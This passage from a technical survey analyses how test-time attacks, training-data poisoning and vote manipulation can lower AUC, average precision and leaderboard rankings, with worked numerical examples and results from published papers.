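*Maximization of Average Precision for Deep Learning with Adversarial Ranking Robustness*, by Li, Tong and Yang, shows how altering a single image can lower average precision (AP). For each positive, AP takes the share of positives among all examples ranked at or above it, and then averages these shares. Li, Tong and Yang trained a network to pick out trucks in CIFAR-10 using TRADES, a standard adversarial-training method that penalises any difference between the network's predictions for an image before and after an attack. On a small set of clean images, the network had an accuracy of 0.9 and an AP of 1.0. After PGD altered one image, accuracy stayed at 0.9 but AP fell to 0.6.

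These figures fit a set of ten images with two trucks, one of which already scored below the decision threshold. Moving that truck from second place to last changes no predicted label. The share of positives among the images ranked at or above it falls from 2/2 to 2/10, so AP becomes (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6. AUC would fall from 1 to 0.5, the largest drop that altering one image can cause when the smaller class has two members.

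The effect would be far smaller on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 trucks and 9,000 other images. Starting from a perfect ranking, moving one truck to the bottom lowers AP by only 0.0009, while moving one non-truck image to the top lowers it by 0.0065, because that image then ranks above every truck. AUC falls more from moving the truck (0.001) than from moving the other image (about 0.0001). An attacker who can alter only a few examples would therefore choose different targets for the two metrics.

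TRADES measures the change in each prediction separately and averages the results, so a large change to one rare positive barely affects its penalty. Li and colleagues added a penalty that compares whole lists. It converts the scores into each example's probability of being ranked first,

exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all examples,

and measures how far these probabilities diverge before and after the attack. If an attack lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so do these probabilities, so the penalty is zero. TRADES would still penalise the shift.

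In training, the attacker and the defender have different objectives. The attacker perturbs each image separately to cause a wrong prediction, as test-time attacks usually do, while the defender tries to keep the list stable. The best version combined the list penalty with a TRADES-style penalty and a loss designed for AP. The main tests again altered every image, by up to 8/255 per pixel. The figures below are AP on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack, with the CIFAR results averaged over ten tasks:

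| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | Tunnel scenes clean | Tunnel scenes attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.894 | 0.053 | 0.709 | 0.026 | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| TRADES | 0.563 | 0.288 | 0.398 | 0.177 | 0.446 | 0.186 |
| AP loss with TRADES-style penalty | 0.611 | 0.311 | 0.447 | 0.211 | 0.577 | 0.271 |
| AP loss with list penalty | 0.635 | 0.295 | 0.463 | 0.196 | 0.573 | 0.292 |
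| AP loss with both penalties | 0.653 | 0.330 | 0.468 | 0.219 | 0.556 | 0.299 |

The tunnel scenes are from BDD100K, a collection of driving videos. An AP of 0.053 on CIFAR-10 is almost the lowest possible, since AP would still be 0.052 if all 1,000 positives ranked below all 9,000 negatives. As in the *AdAUC* experiments, a small change to every image almost completely reversed the ranking.

The combined method beats TRADES on both clean and attacked images, but the list penalty accounts for only part of the gain. On the two CIFAR sets, half or more of the improvement under attack comes from replacing the classification loss in TRADES with an AP loss. Under attack, the list penalty alone does worse than the TRADES-style penalty on the CIFAR sets but better on the tunnel scenes. Under APGD, a stronger version of PGD, the list penalty alone falls to 0.259 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.284 for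 TRADES and 0.325 for the combined method. All the defences considerably reduce performance on clean images.

The score distributions help explain why TRADES protects rankings poorly. On unbalanced data, its scores cluster near a small value, so even slight shifts change their order. Li and colleagues' method produces more widely spread scores, and although the attack still moves them, the gaps are usually large enough to preserve the order.

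### Limiting total movement

*DRAUC* limits the average squared distance the data can move, rather than the number of examples that can be altered. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data.

A numerical example in the paper shows how cheaply an attacker can exploit a rare class under such a limit. One positive scores 0.99 and 99 negatives score 0.01. The cheapest way to remove the separation is to move all 100 examples to 0.0198, which requires an average squared movement of about 0.0095 by the paper's formula. Nearly all of that comes from the positive. Moving the positive alone all the way to 0.01 costs 0.0096, only 1% more. A limit on total movement thus permits an attack on a single example at almost the same price as the best attack on all of them. (All the scores tie at these points,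 so AUC is 0.5 under the usual convention, and a tiny further move takes it to 0.)

To close this loophole, *DRAUC* proposes a second version with a separate limit for each class. This version averages the lone positive's movement over the positives only, so the same attack counts as 0.96 against the limit instead of 0.0096. The separate limits also address a training problem. If the attacker can make rare positives look like negatives while using little of the limit, the network in effect learns from mislabelled examples.

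Under a limit on total movement, how far one example can move depends on how far the others move, so *DRAUC* penalizes movement instead. The attacker can then treat each example separately, moving it as long as the extra loss exceeds the extra penalty. Training adjusts the strength of the penalty along with the network's weights.

The tests used corrupted images instead of attacks, so they measure robustness to accidental damage. With a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 20% positives, the version of *DRAUC* with separate limits had an AUC of 0.902 on corrupted images, compared with 0.869 for cross-entropy. On clean images it was slightly worse, at 0.943 against 0.956. With 1% positives, the gain over cross-entropy on corrupted images shrank to about 0.01. The two versions differed by less than 0.01 on corrupted images in all of these 32-layer CIFAR-10 tests.

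### Measuring the size of ranking errors

AUC counts how many pairs are in the wrong order but ignores how wrong they are. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, propose a Fragility Index that takes the size of each error into account. For each pair, the ranking error is the negative's score minus the positive's. The index asks how quickly the average error can grow as the data shift. It is the smallest number c for which

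average error after a shift ≤ target + c × size of the shift

holds for every possible shift. Lower values are better, and the usual target is zero.

In one example, classifiers A and B both give two positives scores of 0.6 and 0.9. A gives the two negatives scores of 0.2 and 0.7, while B gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Both classifiers have an accuracy and an AUC of 0.75, but the gap between the two misranked scores is twice as large for B. The index is 0.073 for A and 0.163 for B. In a simulated data set, logistic regression and a random forest both had an AUC of about 0.904, but the index was 0.211 for logistic regression and 0.125 for the random forest.

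An attacker would also find B easier to damage, since one of its correct pairs has a gap of only 0.1, while the smallest such gap in A is 0.2. But the index does not measure vulnerability to attack in general. These calculations measure the size of a shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so pairs can become more or less common but their scores never change. A classifier that ranks every positive above every negative by exactly 0.01 has an index of 0, the best possible value, because no reweighting of its pairs can produce an error, but an attacker who could move every score by 0.006 would reverse every pair.

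Cui and colleagues also train models under a different measure, the Wasserstein distance, which allows inputs to change. This is closer to an adversarial attack, but like *DRAUC* it doesn't limit how many examples are altered.

### One perturbation for every image

In *Towards Nonlinear Sparse AUC Maximization via Compositional Stochastic Hard Thresholding*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Liu and Gu developed an algorithm for training sparse models, in which only a limited number of weights can be nonzero. After each gradient step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. They then adapted it into an attack that tries to lower AUC instead of raising it. In place of a model's weights, the attack optimizes the entries of a single perturbation added to every image.

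"Sparse" here means that the perturbation changes only some of the pixel values. It does not refer to the number of images altered, since all of them receive the same perturbation. Because the perturbation is shared, the attacker cannot choose a separate one for each example, and against a linear model it could not change AUC.

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images of cats and dogs to compute the perturbation and 5,000 to test it. They report the fooling ratio, the share of images whose predicted label changes. Their attack's ratio ranged from 42.5% to 48.2% across five networks and was the highest of the attacks compared on four of them. On VGG-19 it beat the next-best attack by only 0.04 percentage points. The comparison is uneven because the other attacks could change each pixel value by at most 10, while this one had a limit on the overall Euclidean length of the perturbation, so it could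 change a few pixels much more.

A fooling ratio near 50% is weak evidence that AUC fell. If cats and dogs are equally common and the network is accurate, a perturbation that makes every image look like a dog changes about half of the labels. Every dog could still score above every cat, so AUC need not fall. Without the AUC under attack, the results show only that an attack designed to lower AUC can change labels.

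### Altering only a few images

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to attack a neural network's AUC by altering only a few chosen test examples. Recent studies of attacked AUC instead limit how much each input can change. For example, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) tests how well a model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its incorrect ones, and varies the permitted pixel change from 2/255 to 16/255. Like the mixed-integer program, it writes the attacked AUC as an average over pairs, but it has no variable for whether to attack an item.

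The closest experiments attack only one class. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests detectors that separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and reports AUC when only one of these groups is attacked. Its defence kept AUC above 94% in these tests. Such results supply the one-class figures missing from *AdAUC*, and could show the average effect of altering a random share of the examples, but not the effect of altering the most damaging ones.

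Existing tools would be enough for that experiment. Because each image can be attacked independently, a researcher could run PGD once on each image, record its score before and after, and give both scores to the mixed-integer program, which would choose the k images to alter. A real attack could achieve the resulting AUC, but the result would not guarantee that no attack could lower the AUC further, because PGD may underestimate how far each score can be moved.

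The surrogate loss would be a poor substitute for the program in that last step. If a positive already scores below every negative, lowering its score raises the total square loss more than lowering any other positive's score by the same amount, because its score is the furthest below the negatives' scores. But none of its pairs are correctly ordered, so lowering its score further cannot reduce AUC. An attacker who picked targets by their effect on the loss would therefore use part of the budget on an image that cannot lower AUC.

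## Attacks on training data and on comparisons

Because poisoning changes the model itself, a single altered training example can reverse the ranking of a whole test set.

Suppose the ten scores used so far are the values of a single feature, and the model's score is that feature times a weight w learned in training. Any positive w gives an AUC of 0.875, and any negative w reverses the ranking and gives 0.125. If training minimises the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−gap)), over all pairs, w has the same sign as the positives' mean minus the negatives' mean. These means are 0.675 and 0.358, so w is positive. An attacker who changes one training positive from 0.90 to −0.50 lowers the positives' mean to 0.325, which makes w negative. On test data with the original ten values, AUC then drops from 0.875 to 0.125. Altering one test example while the model stays fixed could lower AUC only to 0.625.

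### One optimisation inside another

The attacker chooses up to k changes, the model trains on the result, and only then does anyone measure AUC. With n positives and m negatives in the test data, the problem is:

minimise AUC(θ′) = (1 / nm) × (number of test pairs in which θ′ scores the positive higher)

subject to

D′ differs from the original training data D in at most k examples

θ′ = the weights that training on D′ produces.

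The last line is itself an optimisation problem, because training means finding the weights that minimise a loss. This makes poisoning much harder to compute than an attack on a fixed model. All the changes affect the AUC through the same weights, so the attacker can no longer work out the best change to each example separately.

Trying every combination of label flips soon becomes impractical. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and each requires a new training run. At one millisecond per run, the search would take 21 hours.

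### Certifying the worst case exactly

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (February 2026) combines the attack, the training and the test in a single program. As in the fixed-model program, 0/1 variables record which examples the attacker alters, and other variables hold the altered features and labels.

The program then reproduces training step by step. Each step of gradient descent becomes a constraint:

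new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch.

For classification, the training loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), where y is 1 or −1. An example contributes to the gradient only when its loss is above zero, so the program needs a 0/1 variable for every example at every step that uses it. One test made four training passes over 80 examples of iris flowers, which requires 320 of these variables. Both the weights and the altered data are unknown, so the constraints also contain products of variables, which makes the program quadratic and harder to solve than the linear program for a fixed model.

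The guarantee covers one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, so a different random seed requires a new certificate.

The experiments used only linear models, with Gurobi 13.0 and a time limit of one hour per problem. On Halfmoons, an artificial data set of two interlocking crescents with 100 training and 40 test points, the solver found the provably worst label flips for budgets of up to five. For larger budgets it ran out of time, partly because the relaxation becomes looser as the budget grows, but it still gave a valid upper bound on the damage.

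The solver handled a larger budget on a regression problem, predicting the progression of diabetes from ten features. The attacker could change 50 of the 320 training labels by up to 0.5 each. The goal was denial of service, meaning that the attacker maximizes the total training loss so that the model never converges. The optimal attack made the loss oscillate throughout training. A budget of 50 may have been manageable because squared-error loss needs no 0/1 variables for the training steps.

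Earlier certification methods bound the effect of poisoning step by step through training, and the bound gets looser with each step. On all these small data sets, their guaranteed minimum test accuracy was 0%.

### Replacing accuracy with AUC

For classification, *Exact Certification* certifies the number of test errors. If AUC replaced that count, the encoding of training would stay the same, but the final part of the program would need one 0/1 variable for each positive-negative pair instead of one for each test prediction. If the 40 Halfmoons test points are split evenly between the classes, that means 400 variables instead of 40.

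Each pair would have the same big-M constraint as in the fixed-model program, but both scores now depend on the unknown weights, so M must be at least the largest gap between them that any permitted poisoning could produce. The solver can fix a pair's indicator in advance only if the pair's order is the same for all the weights that poisoning could produce. Otherwise, the indicator must remain a 0/1 variable, as in programs that train a model to maximise AUC. The diabetes problem would also need two classes of patient before AUC could apply.

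A certificate for accuracy implies a crude one for AUC. Correctly classified positives score above the threshold and correctly classified negatives score below it, so every such pair is ranked correctly. If no attack can cause more than e test errors, and e is no larger than the smaller class, AUC cannot fall below 1 − e/min(n, m). With 20 test points in each class and at most five errors, AUC is at least 0.75. The true minimum may be much higher, because a misclassified positive can still outrank most of the negatives.

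Looser guarantees are available for attackers who adapt as training proceeds. Under the fixed seed in *Exact Certification*, watching the training gives a fully informed attacker no advantage, because they could have calculated every step beforehand. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a model that learns continuously from a random stream, in which each new data point has a fixed probability of being poisoned. They prove that, for any function λ of the weights, the long-run average harm is no greater than the maximum of

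harm(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ)

over all weights θ and all permitted poisoned points. Over a long run the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average of this expression is the average harm, which cannot exceed the maximum.

For instance, suppose a learner estimates a mean whose true value is 0, and moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new value. If 5% of the values are poisoned and none can exceed 10, choosing λ(θ) = θ/η shows that the attacker can raise the estimate by at most 0.5 on average. Bose and colleagues obtain computable bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers. One could define harm as 1 − AUC, but their classifier results bound a loss, and finding a useful λ for AUC would be a separate problem.

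### Poisoning a graph

Exact methods cannot handle larger models, so researchers rely on gradients. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) measures how a gradient-based attack affects AUC in link prediction, the task of guessing which nodes of a network are connected. Real links are the positives and unconnected pairs of nodes are the negatives.

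The target was a variational graph auto-encoder, a neural network that learns a vector for each node and uses these vectors to score possible links. The attacker could add or remove between 1% and 5% of the links in three citation networks:

| Network | Nodes | Links | Links altered at 1% | Links altered at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 54 | 271 |
| Citeseer | 3,312 | 4,732 | 47 | 237 |
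| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 443 | 2,217 |

The attacker knows the whole graph but not the details of the target model, so they train a substitute. At each pass through the data, they calculate an attack loss, here a weighted cross-entropy that is high when the substitute predicts links wrongly. After training, they add up these losses and calculate how changing each possible link would affect the total. They then add or remove links, starting with those that have the largest effect, until they reach the limit on changes.

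On all three networks, AUC and average precision (AP) fell further as the budget grew. Moving the same number of links at random lowered both by less. Li and colleagues plot these drops without listing the values, and they describe their attack's advantage over earlier ones as slight.

The reported figures for attacks on single links are based on 20 attempts for each setting. The attack made the model predict a chosen false link in 100% of attempts on Cora and Citeseer and 90% on Pubmed, even with the 1% budget. Hiding a real link succeeded in only 40% to 50% of attempts. These success rates are a poor guide to the effect on AUC, since raising one false link above every real one lowers AUC by only 1/m, where m is the number of negatives in the test set.

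A real attacker could lower the AUC to the measured value, but a better attack might lower it further. The method uses a substitute model and maximises its cross-entropy instead of the number of misranked pairs. It also ranks all the possible changes once, without checking how the first few alter the effect of the rest. There is no solver bound on how much lower the AUC could go.

### Rankings built from votes

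Some rankings use comparisons as training data, such as votes between two candidates or two chatbots. A fitting procedure gives each item a score that agrees with the votes as well as possible.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attack against Estimating from Pairwise Comparisons*, wrote an attack on such rankings as an integer program. Let w_ij be the number of votes for item i over item j, and θ_i the score of item i. The attacker chooses new vote counts to

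maximise the sum of w_ij (1 − θ_i + θ_j)² over all ordered pairs

subject to

total change in the vote counts ≤ b

change in each vote count ≤ l

every w_ij is a non-negative whole number.

Flipping a vote lowers one count and raises another, so it uses two units of b. Ma and colleagues also require the attack to change the votes as little as possible, and they consider the integer problem too hard to solve directly. They relax it by replacing counts with shares of the total vote, which can be fractions, and by replacing b and l with a single limit α on the distance between the old and new shares. They solve the relaxed problem, convert the shares back into votes and round.

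The attack has two versions. In the "dynamic" attack, θ is the set of scores fitted to the clean votes. In the "static" attack, the attacker doesn't know those scores, and θ minimises the same loss that the attacker maximises. Neither version directly minimises the quality of the ranking that results from refitting to the poisoned votes, so neither solves the full two-level problem.

Kendall's τ is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. With ten simulated items and no noise in the votes, τ starts at 1. The static attack has no effect when its limit, α, is 0.0001, lowers τ to −0.689 at 0.001 (seven of the 45 pairs still in order), and completely reverses the ranking at 0.01. At α = 0.1, however, τ rises to −0.822. With 50 items, the dynamic attack lowers τ to −0.749 at the smallest limit tested, one millionth, but leaves the ranking perfect at 0.01.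 An attacker with a larger limit could always reuse the smaller attack, so τ in the true worst case could never rise as the limit grew. These attacks therefore do not always find the worst case.

α is also not a number of votes. In the ten-item simulation, τ became negative once votes contradicting the true order outnumbered those supporting it. That is a very large change to the votes, so the experiment does not show that a few votes can reverse a ranking.

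Vote-based rankings differ from AUC in two ways. First, an attacker changes one comparison at a time, whereas a single score in AUC counts in many pairs. The order of two items in a vote-based ranking also depends on all the votes that link them, directly or through other items. Second, the items are not divided into positive and negative classes. Kendall's τ covers every pair of items, while AUC covers only pairs of one positive and one negative.

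### How few votes change a leaderboard

People often care most about which item ranks first, and very few votes can decide it. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) counted the changes needed to replace the top item in seven rankings, including leaderboards of language models. The rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, in which an item i with score θ_i beats an item j with score θ_j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

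For each vote, they estimated how much removing it, reversing it or adding another would narrow the gap between the top two. They applied the most effective changes first and then refitted the scores to confirm the result. The budget was 5% of the votes:

| Ranking | Votes | Reversed | Removed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (55k) | 57,477 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena (LLM judges) | 49,938 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
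| Vision Arena | 29,849 | 25 | 50 | not within budget |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 12 | 179 | not within budget |
| MT-Bench | 3,355 | 46 | 92 | not within budget |
| NBA teams | 109,892 | 15 | 24 | 55 |
| Tennis players | 278 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The table gives upper bounds on the minimum number of votes, because refitting the scores confirmed each change of leader. The true minimum could be lower, since the search is greedy and relies on estimates.

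A change of leader may mean only that the top two were nearly tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, which requires the lower-ranked item to overtake the higher one with no overlap between their 95% confidence intervals. In the 55k Chatbot Arena data, reversing one vote swaps the models ranked 22nd and 23rd, but passing the stricter test requires reversing 12. Across the data sets, the stricter test required about 13 times as many changes on average.

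The ranking as a whole is much more stable than the identity of the top-ranked model. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes in the same data lowered Kendall's τ only to about 0.985, meaning that roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. AUC is also an average over many pairs, so it resembles Kendall's τ more than the identity of the top-ranked model. For a fixed model tested on 57,477 examples in two nearly equal classes, altering three examples could lower AUC by only about 0.0001.

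### When a fitted ranking reverses

A model that learns its ranking from examples lacks that stability, as the change of sign in w showed. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (Werner, 2022) defines the order-inversal breakdown point as the smallest fraction of training examples an attacker must replace to reverse the sign of every nonzero weight in a linear model. This reverses the ranking if the model has one feature, but may not reverse it completely if the model has several, because the weights may also change in relative size.

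The breakdown point depends heavily on the training loss. Suppose first that training directly minimises the number of misranked pairs, and that there is one feature, which ranks the original data perfectly. If the outcome is continuous, every two examples form a pair. An attacker who replaces a fraction c of a large data set leaves about (1 − c)² of the pairs unchanged, and can place the new examples so that the reversed ranking orders all the other pairs correctly. The reversed ranking then misranks fewer pairs than the original ranking once (1 − c)² falls below one half, which happens when c exceeds 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. With 100 examples, the attacker needs to replace 30.

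Werner gives the same 29% for data with two classes, using an attack that alters equal numbers of examples in two classes of equal size. The same share is needed to lower a fixed model's AUC from 1 to 0.5 when the attacker must alter both classes equally. Training that maximises AUC switches to the reversed ranking as soon as the original ranking has an AUC below 0.5 on the poisoned data. An attacker who concentrates on one class therefore needs to alter fewer examples, as with a fixed model, and just over 25% of the data is enough when the classes are the same size.

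Most practical methods use a surrogate loss that grows without limit as a pair becomes more badly misranked, and these methods are far more fragile. With one feature, a single extreme example can reverse the ranking, no matter how large the data set is. With p features, p + 1 examples are enough, provided the data set has at least p + 2. For a model with ten features and 1,000 training examples, that is 11 examples (1.1%). The attacker places one outlier as a starting point and one more along each feature's axis, so that keeping the original sign of any weight would make the loss very large.

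With the ten values, altering one example reversed the model trained with the logistic loss. A model trained to maximise AUC directly would keep its positive weight after one change, because the original ranking would still have an AUC of at least 0.625 on the poisoned data. Reversing it would take two changes, which can lower that AUC to 0.375. The one-example attack on the logistic loss also depends on an extreme feature value. If the feature had to stay between 0 and 1, no single change could reverse that model.

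For models that have several features and minimise the number of misranked pairs, Werner's upper bounds approach 100% as the number of features grows. These high bounds do not make the models safe, because a better attack might need fewer examples, and an attack can ruin AUC without reversing every weight. For example, if one feature has a weight of 1 and another, on the same scale, has a weight of 0.01, reversing only the first weight would reverse most of the ranking.

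Werner recommends losses that level off for badly misranked pairs, although these are harder to optimise. The usual alternative in robust statistics is to discard the examples that fit worst and train again, but this is unreliable for rankings because each error involves a pair of examples rather than a single example. In one of Werner's examples, one point has an outcome far above the trend. The next point fits the trend well but appears misranked because its outcome is lower than its neighbour's. This method would therefore discard it and keep the outlier.

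## When AUC falls further than accuracy, and when it does not

Altering one test example changes at most one prediction, so it lowers accuracy by at most 1/(n + m). It can lower AUC by as much as 1/min(n, m), because the example forms a pair with every member of the other class. The ratio of the AUC limit to the accuracy limit is (n + m)/min(n, m), or one divided by the smaller class's share of the data. This ratio is 2 when the classes are equal in size, about 29 for the IEEE-CIS fraud data, and 100 when 1% of examples are positive.

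The extreme case is a data set with one positive. If 99 negatives rank below it and the attacker moves it to the bottom, accuracy falls from 1 to 0.99 and AUC falls from 1 to 0. An early draft of *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* uses such data sets to explain why a good classifier can be a poor ranker. In the published version, Balcan, Bansal and colleagues (2008) measure regret, which is how much worse a model does than the best possible one. If examples are ordered by a score, a classification regret of r can become an AUC regret of nr, where n is the total number of examples. They avoid this by training a classifier on pairs and ranking each example by how many comparisons it wins, which keeps the AUC regret to at most 2r. Most of the gap therefore disappears when errors are counted in pairs.

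Accuracy can also stay high when a model misclassifies nearly every example of a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), an attacker relabelled 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the training examples, and the trained model classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying all of them could lower accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

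### Balanced accuracy closes most of the gap

Most of the difference between accuracy and AUC comes from how they weight the two classes and has little to do with ranking. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives classified correctly and the share of negatives classified correctly. Like AUC, it gives the two classes equal weight however many examples each contains. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing attacks and defences, uses balanced accuracy to allow for class imbalance when measuring how well an attacker can infer private facts about training data.

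Pushing one positive across the threshold lowers balanced accuracy by 1/(2n), and pushing one negative across lowers it by 1/(2m). The limit is therefore 1/(2 min(n, m)), exactly half the limit for AUC. For 1,000 examples, the largest falls from one alteration are:

| Positives | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

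With ten positives, the limit on how far the metric can fall is 50 times higher for balanced accuracy than for accuracy, because balanced accuracy weights the classes equally. The limit for AUC is twice as high again, so switching from AUC to balanced accuracy at most halves the worst-case drop.

A result from Cortes and Mohri, in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*, helps explain the factor of two. Suppose a model misclassifies a share a of the positives and a share b of the negatives, and every ranking consistent with those errors is equally likely. The average AUC is then

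1 − (a + b)/2,

which is the balanced accuracy.

A correctly classified positive always outranks a correctly classified negative, and a misclassified positive always ranks below a misclassified negative. In every other pair, both examples are on the same side of the threshold and can be in either order. AUC therefore lies between (1 − a)(1 − b) and 1 − ab, and balanced accuracy is exactly halfway between these limits. At a threshold of 0.55, the ten scores have a = 1/4 and b = 1/6, so their balanced accuracy is 0.792. Their AUC is 0.875, within the limits of 0.625 and 0.958.

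If the attacker pushes one positive across the threshold in a perfectly ranked data set, balanced accuracy falls by 1/(2n) wherever the positive lands. AUC doesn't fall if the positive stays above every negative, and falls by 1/n if it drops below all of them. In Cortes and Mohri's average, these outcomes are equally likely, but an attacker can choose the worst one.

### Average precision can fall further still

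Boyd also bounds the local sensitivity of average precision (AP). With n positives, where n is at least 2, altering one example changes AP by at most

max[ln(n + 1)/n, (9 + ln(n − 1))/(4(n − 1))] + max[ln(n + 1)/n, (9 + ln n)/(4n)].

The bound has two terms because Boyd treats an alteration as removing one example and adding another. With more than about 25 positives, the bound is close to 2 ln(n)/n. It does not depend on the number of negatives.

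The logarithm comes from negatives that reach the top of the list. In a perfect ranking, the precision at every positive is 1. If the attacker raises one negative to the top, the precision falls to 1/2 at the first positive, 2/3 at the second, and j/(j + 1) at the j-th. These losses add up to 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1), which grows like ln n, and AP falls by this sum divided by n. Each positive also loses one of its m pairs, so AUC falls by only 1/m.

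With 50 positives and 950 negatives, raising one negative to the top lowers AP by 0.070 and AUC by 0.001. Raising five lowers AP to 0.769 and AUC to 0.995. An attacker who controls only negatives can therefore lower AP far more than AUC.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve, which AP estimates, weight mistakes differently. For each positive, AUC counts the share of negatives that score higher. The precision–recall area divides that share by the share of all examples that score higher. This divisor is small near the top of the list, so each mistake there lowers the area more.

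They prove that correcting a misranked pair of neighbours raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision–recall area more near the top. An attacker who creates such a mistake lowers each metric by the amount that correcting it would raise it. In the ten-score data, swapping the positive at 0.80 with the negative at 0.70 lowers AUC by 0.042 and AP by 0.083. Swapping the positive at 0.40 with the negative at 0.35 also lowers AUC by 0.042, but lowers AP by only 0.024.

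In Boyd's privacy experiments on income records and diabetes records, the noise needed to protect individuals caused much larger errors in AP than in AUC. Boyd attributes this to the extra factor of ln n.

### Two attackers with the same budget

All these limits assume that the attacker can move an altered example's score freely. If the attacker can move each score only a limited distance, an attacker who wants to lower accuracy looks for examples with scores close to the threshold, while one who wants to lower AUC looks for examples with scores close to those of the other class.

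Suppose each attacker can alter two of the ten scores by up to 0.14 each, and the classification threshold is 0.55. One of the best attacks on AUC lowers the positives at 0.40 and 0.80 to 0.26 and 0.66. This reverses three pairs and lowers AUC to 18/24, or 0.75. Accuracy stays at 0.8, because the positive at 0.40 was already misclassified and the one at 0.80 remains above the threshold.

The best attack on accuracy alters the positive at 0.60 and the negative at 0.50, the only correctly classified examples that can cross the threshold. Accuracy falls to 0.6, but the attack reverses the order of only this one pair, so AUC falls to 20/24, or 0.833. Testing this model only with attacks on accuracy would miss more than half of the possible fall in AUC.

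Accuracy has further to fall than AUC at small budgets. The largest possible falls with a reach of 0.14 are:

| Budget | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.292 |

After two alterations, no other correctly classified example can reach the threshold, so accuracy stops falling. AUC keeps falling because pairs can change order anywhere in the ranking. If altered examples could move to any score, AUC would fall by 0.25 with one alteration and 0.50 with two, much more than accuracy in both cases.

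### When accuracy falls and AUC does not

In *AdAUC*'s diagram of an attack that raises AUC, accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while AUC rises from 0.714 to 0.762. These values are consistent with ten examples, three in one class and seven in the other, where the attack raises the number of correctly ranked pairs from 15 to 16 out of 21.

AUC can rise only if the attack raises a positive's score or lowers a negative's, and an attacker who cares only about labels has no reason to avoid such changes. In the ten-score data, suppose the attacker raises the negative at 0.50 to 0.56 and lowers the negative at 0.70 to 0.58. The first crosses the threshold and the second stays above it, so accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.7. But the positive at 0.60 now outranks the second negative as well as the first, so AUC rises from 0.875 to 0.917.

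*AdAUC* concludes from its diagram that training on attacks against accuracy cannot make AUC more robust. This conclusion is too strong, because most of the improvement in its own CIFAR-10-LT results came from adversarial training with an ordinary classification loss.

A uniform shift in the scores can greatly lower accuracy without changing AUC, because the scores stay in the same order. Adding 0.46 to each of the ten scores puts them all above 0.55, which lowers accuracy to 0.4 and balanced accuracy to 0.5.

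Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, found a similar failure in a detector that scores how likely an image is to be adversarial. They trained it on images altered by FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and tested it on a weak version of PGD. AUC was 0.999, but accuracy was 0.504 because nearly all the scores were below the threshold of 0.5. About 99% of the clean images scored below 0.001 and over 99% of the attacked images scored above it, so lowering the threshold to 0.001 would have raised accuracy to over 99%.

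A defender can repair this kind of damage by resetting the threshold after the attack, but that does not repair a damaged ranking. *Amulet* reports the highest balanced accuracy over all thresholds, which, like AUC, does not change under a uniform shift. One altered example can still lower this maximum by 1/(2 min(n, m)), so choosing the best threshold does not remove the sensitivity caused by a small class.

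AUC does not depend on the threshold, which is also why Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, call it "a more stable and reliable metric" than true and false positive rates for attacked detectors. For one of their CIFAR-10 detectors, AUC stayed between 0.920 and 0.923 as the attack went from 20 to 500 steps. They attacked every negative and no positives, so their results show how AUC responds to stronger attacks on the same examples, but not how much a few altered positives could lower it.

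### Where the metrics have moved together

In most experiments that report both AUC and accuracy, large attacks lower both. Sterneck and colleagues find that the two metrics "generally follow each other", especially when the attacker knows the model. Their test sets contain equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so the most that altering one example can lower AUC is only twice the most it can lower accuracy.

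Even then, the two metrics can give different impressions of the same failure. When Sterneck and colleagues used a substitute network to attack a detector for CIFAR-100 images, the results were:

| PGD steps | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.364 | 0.430 |
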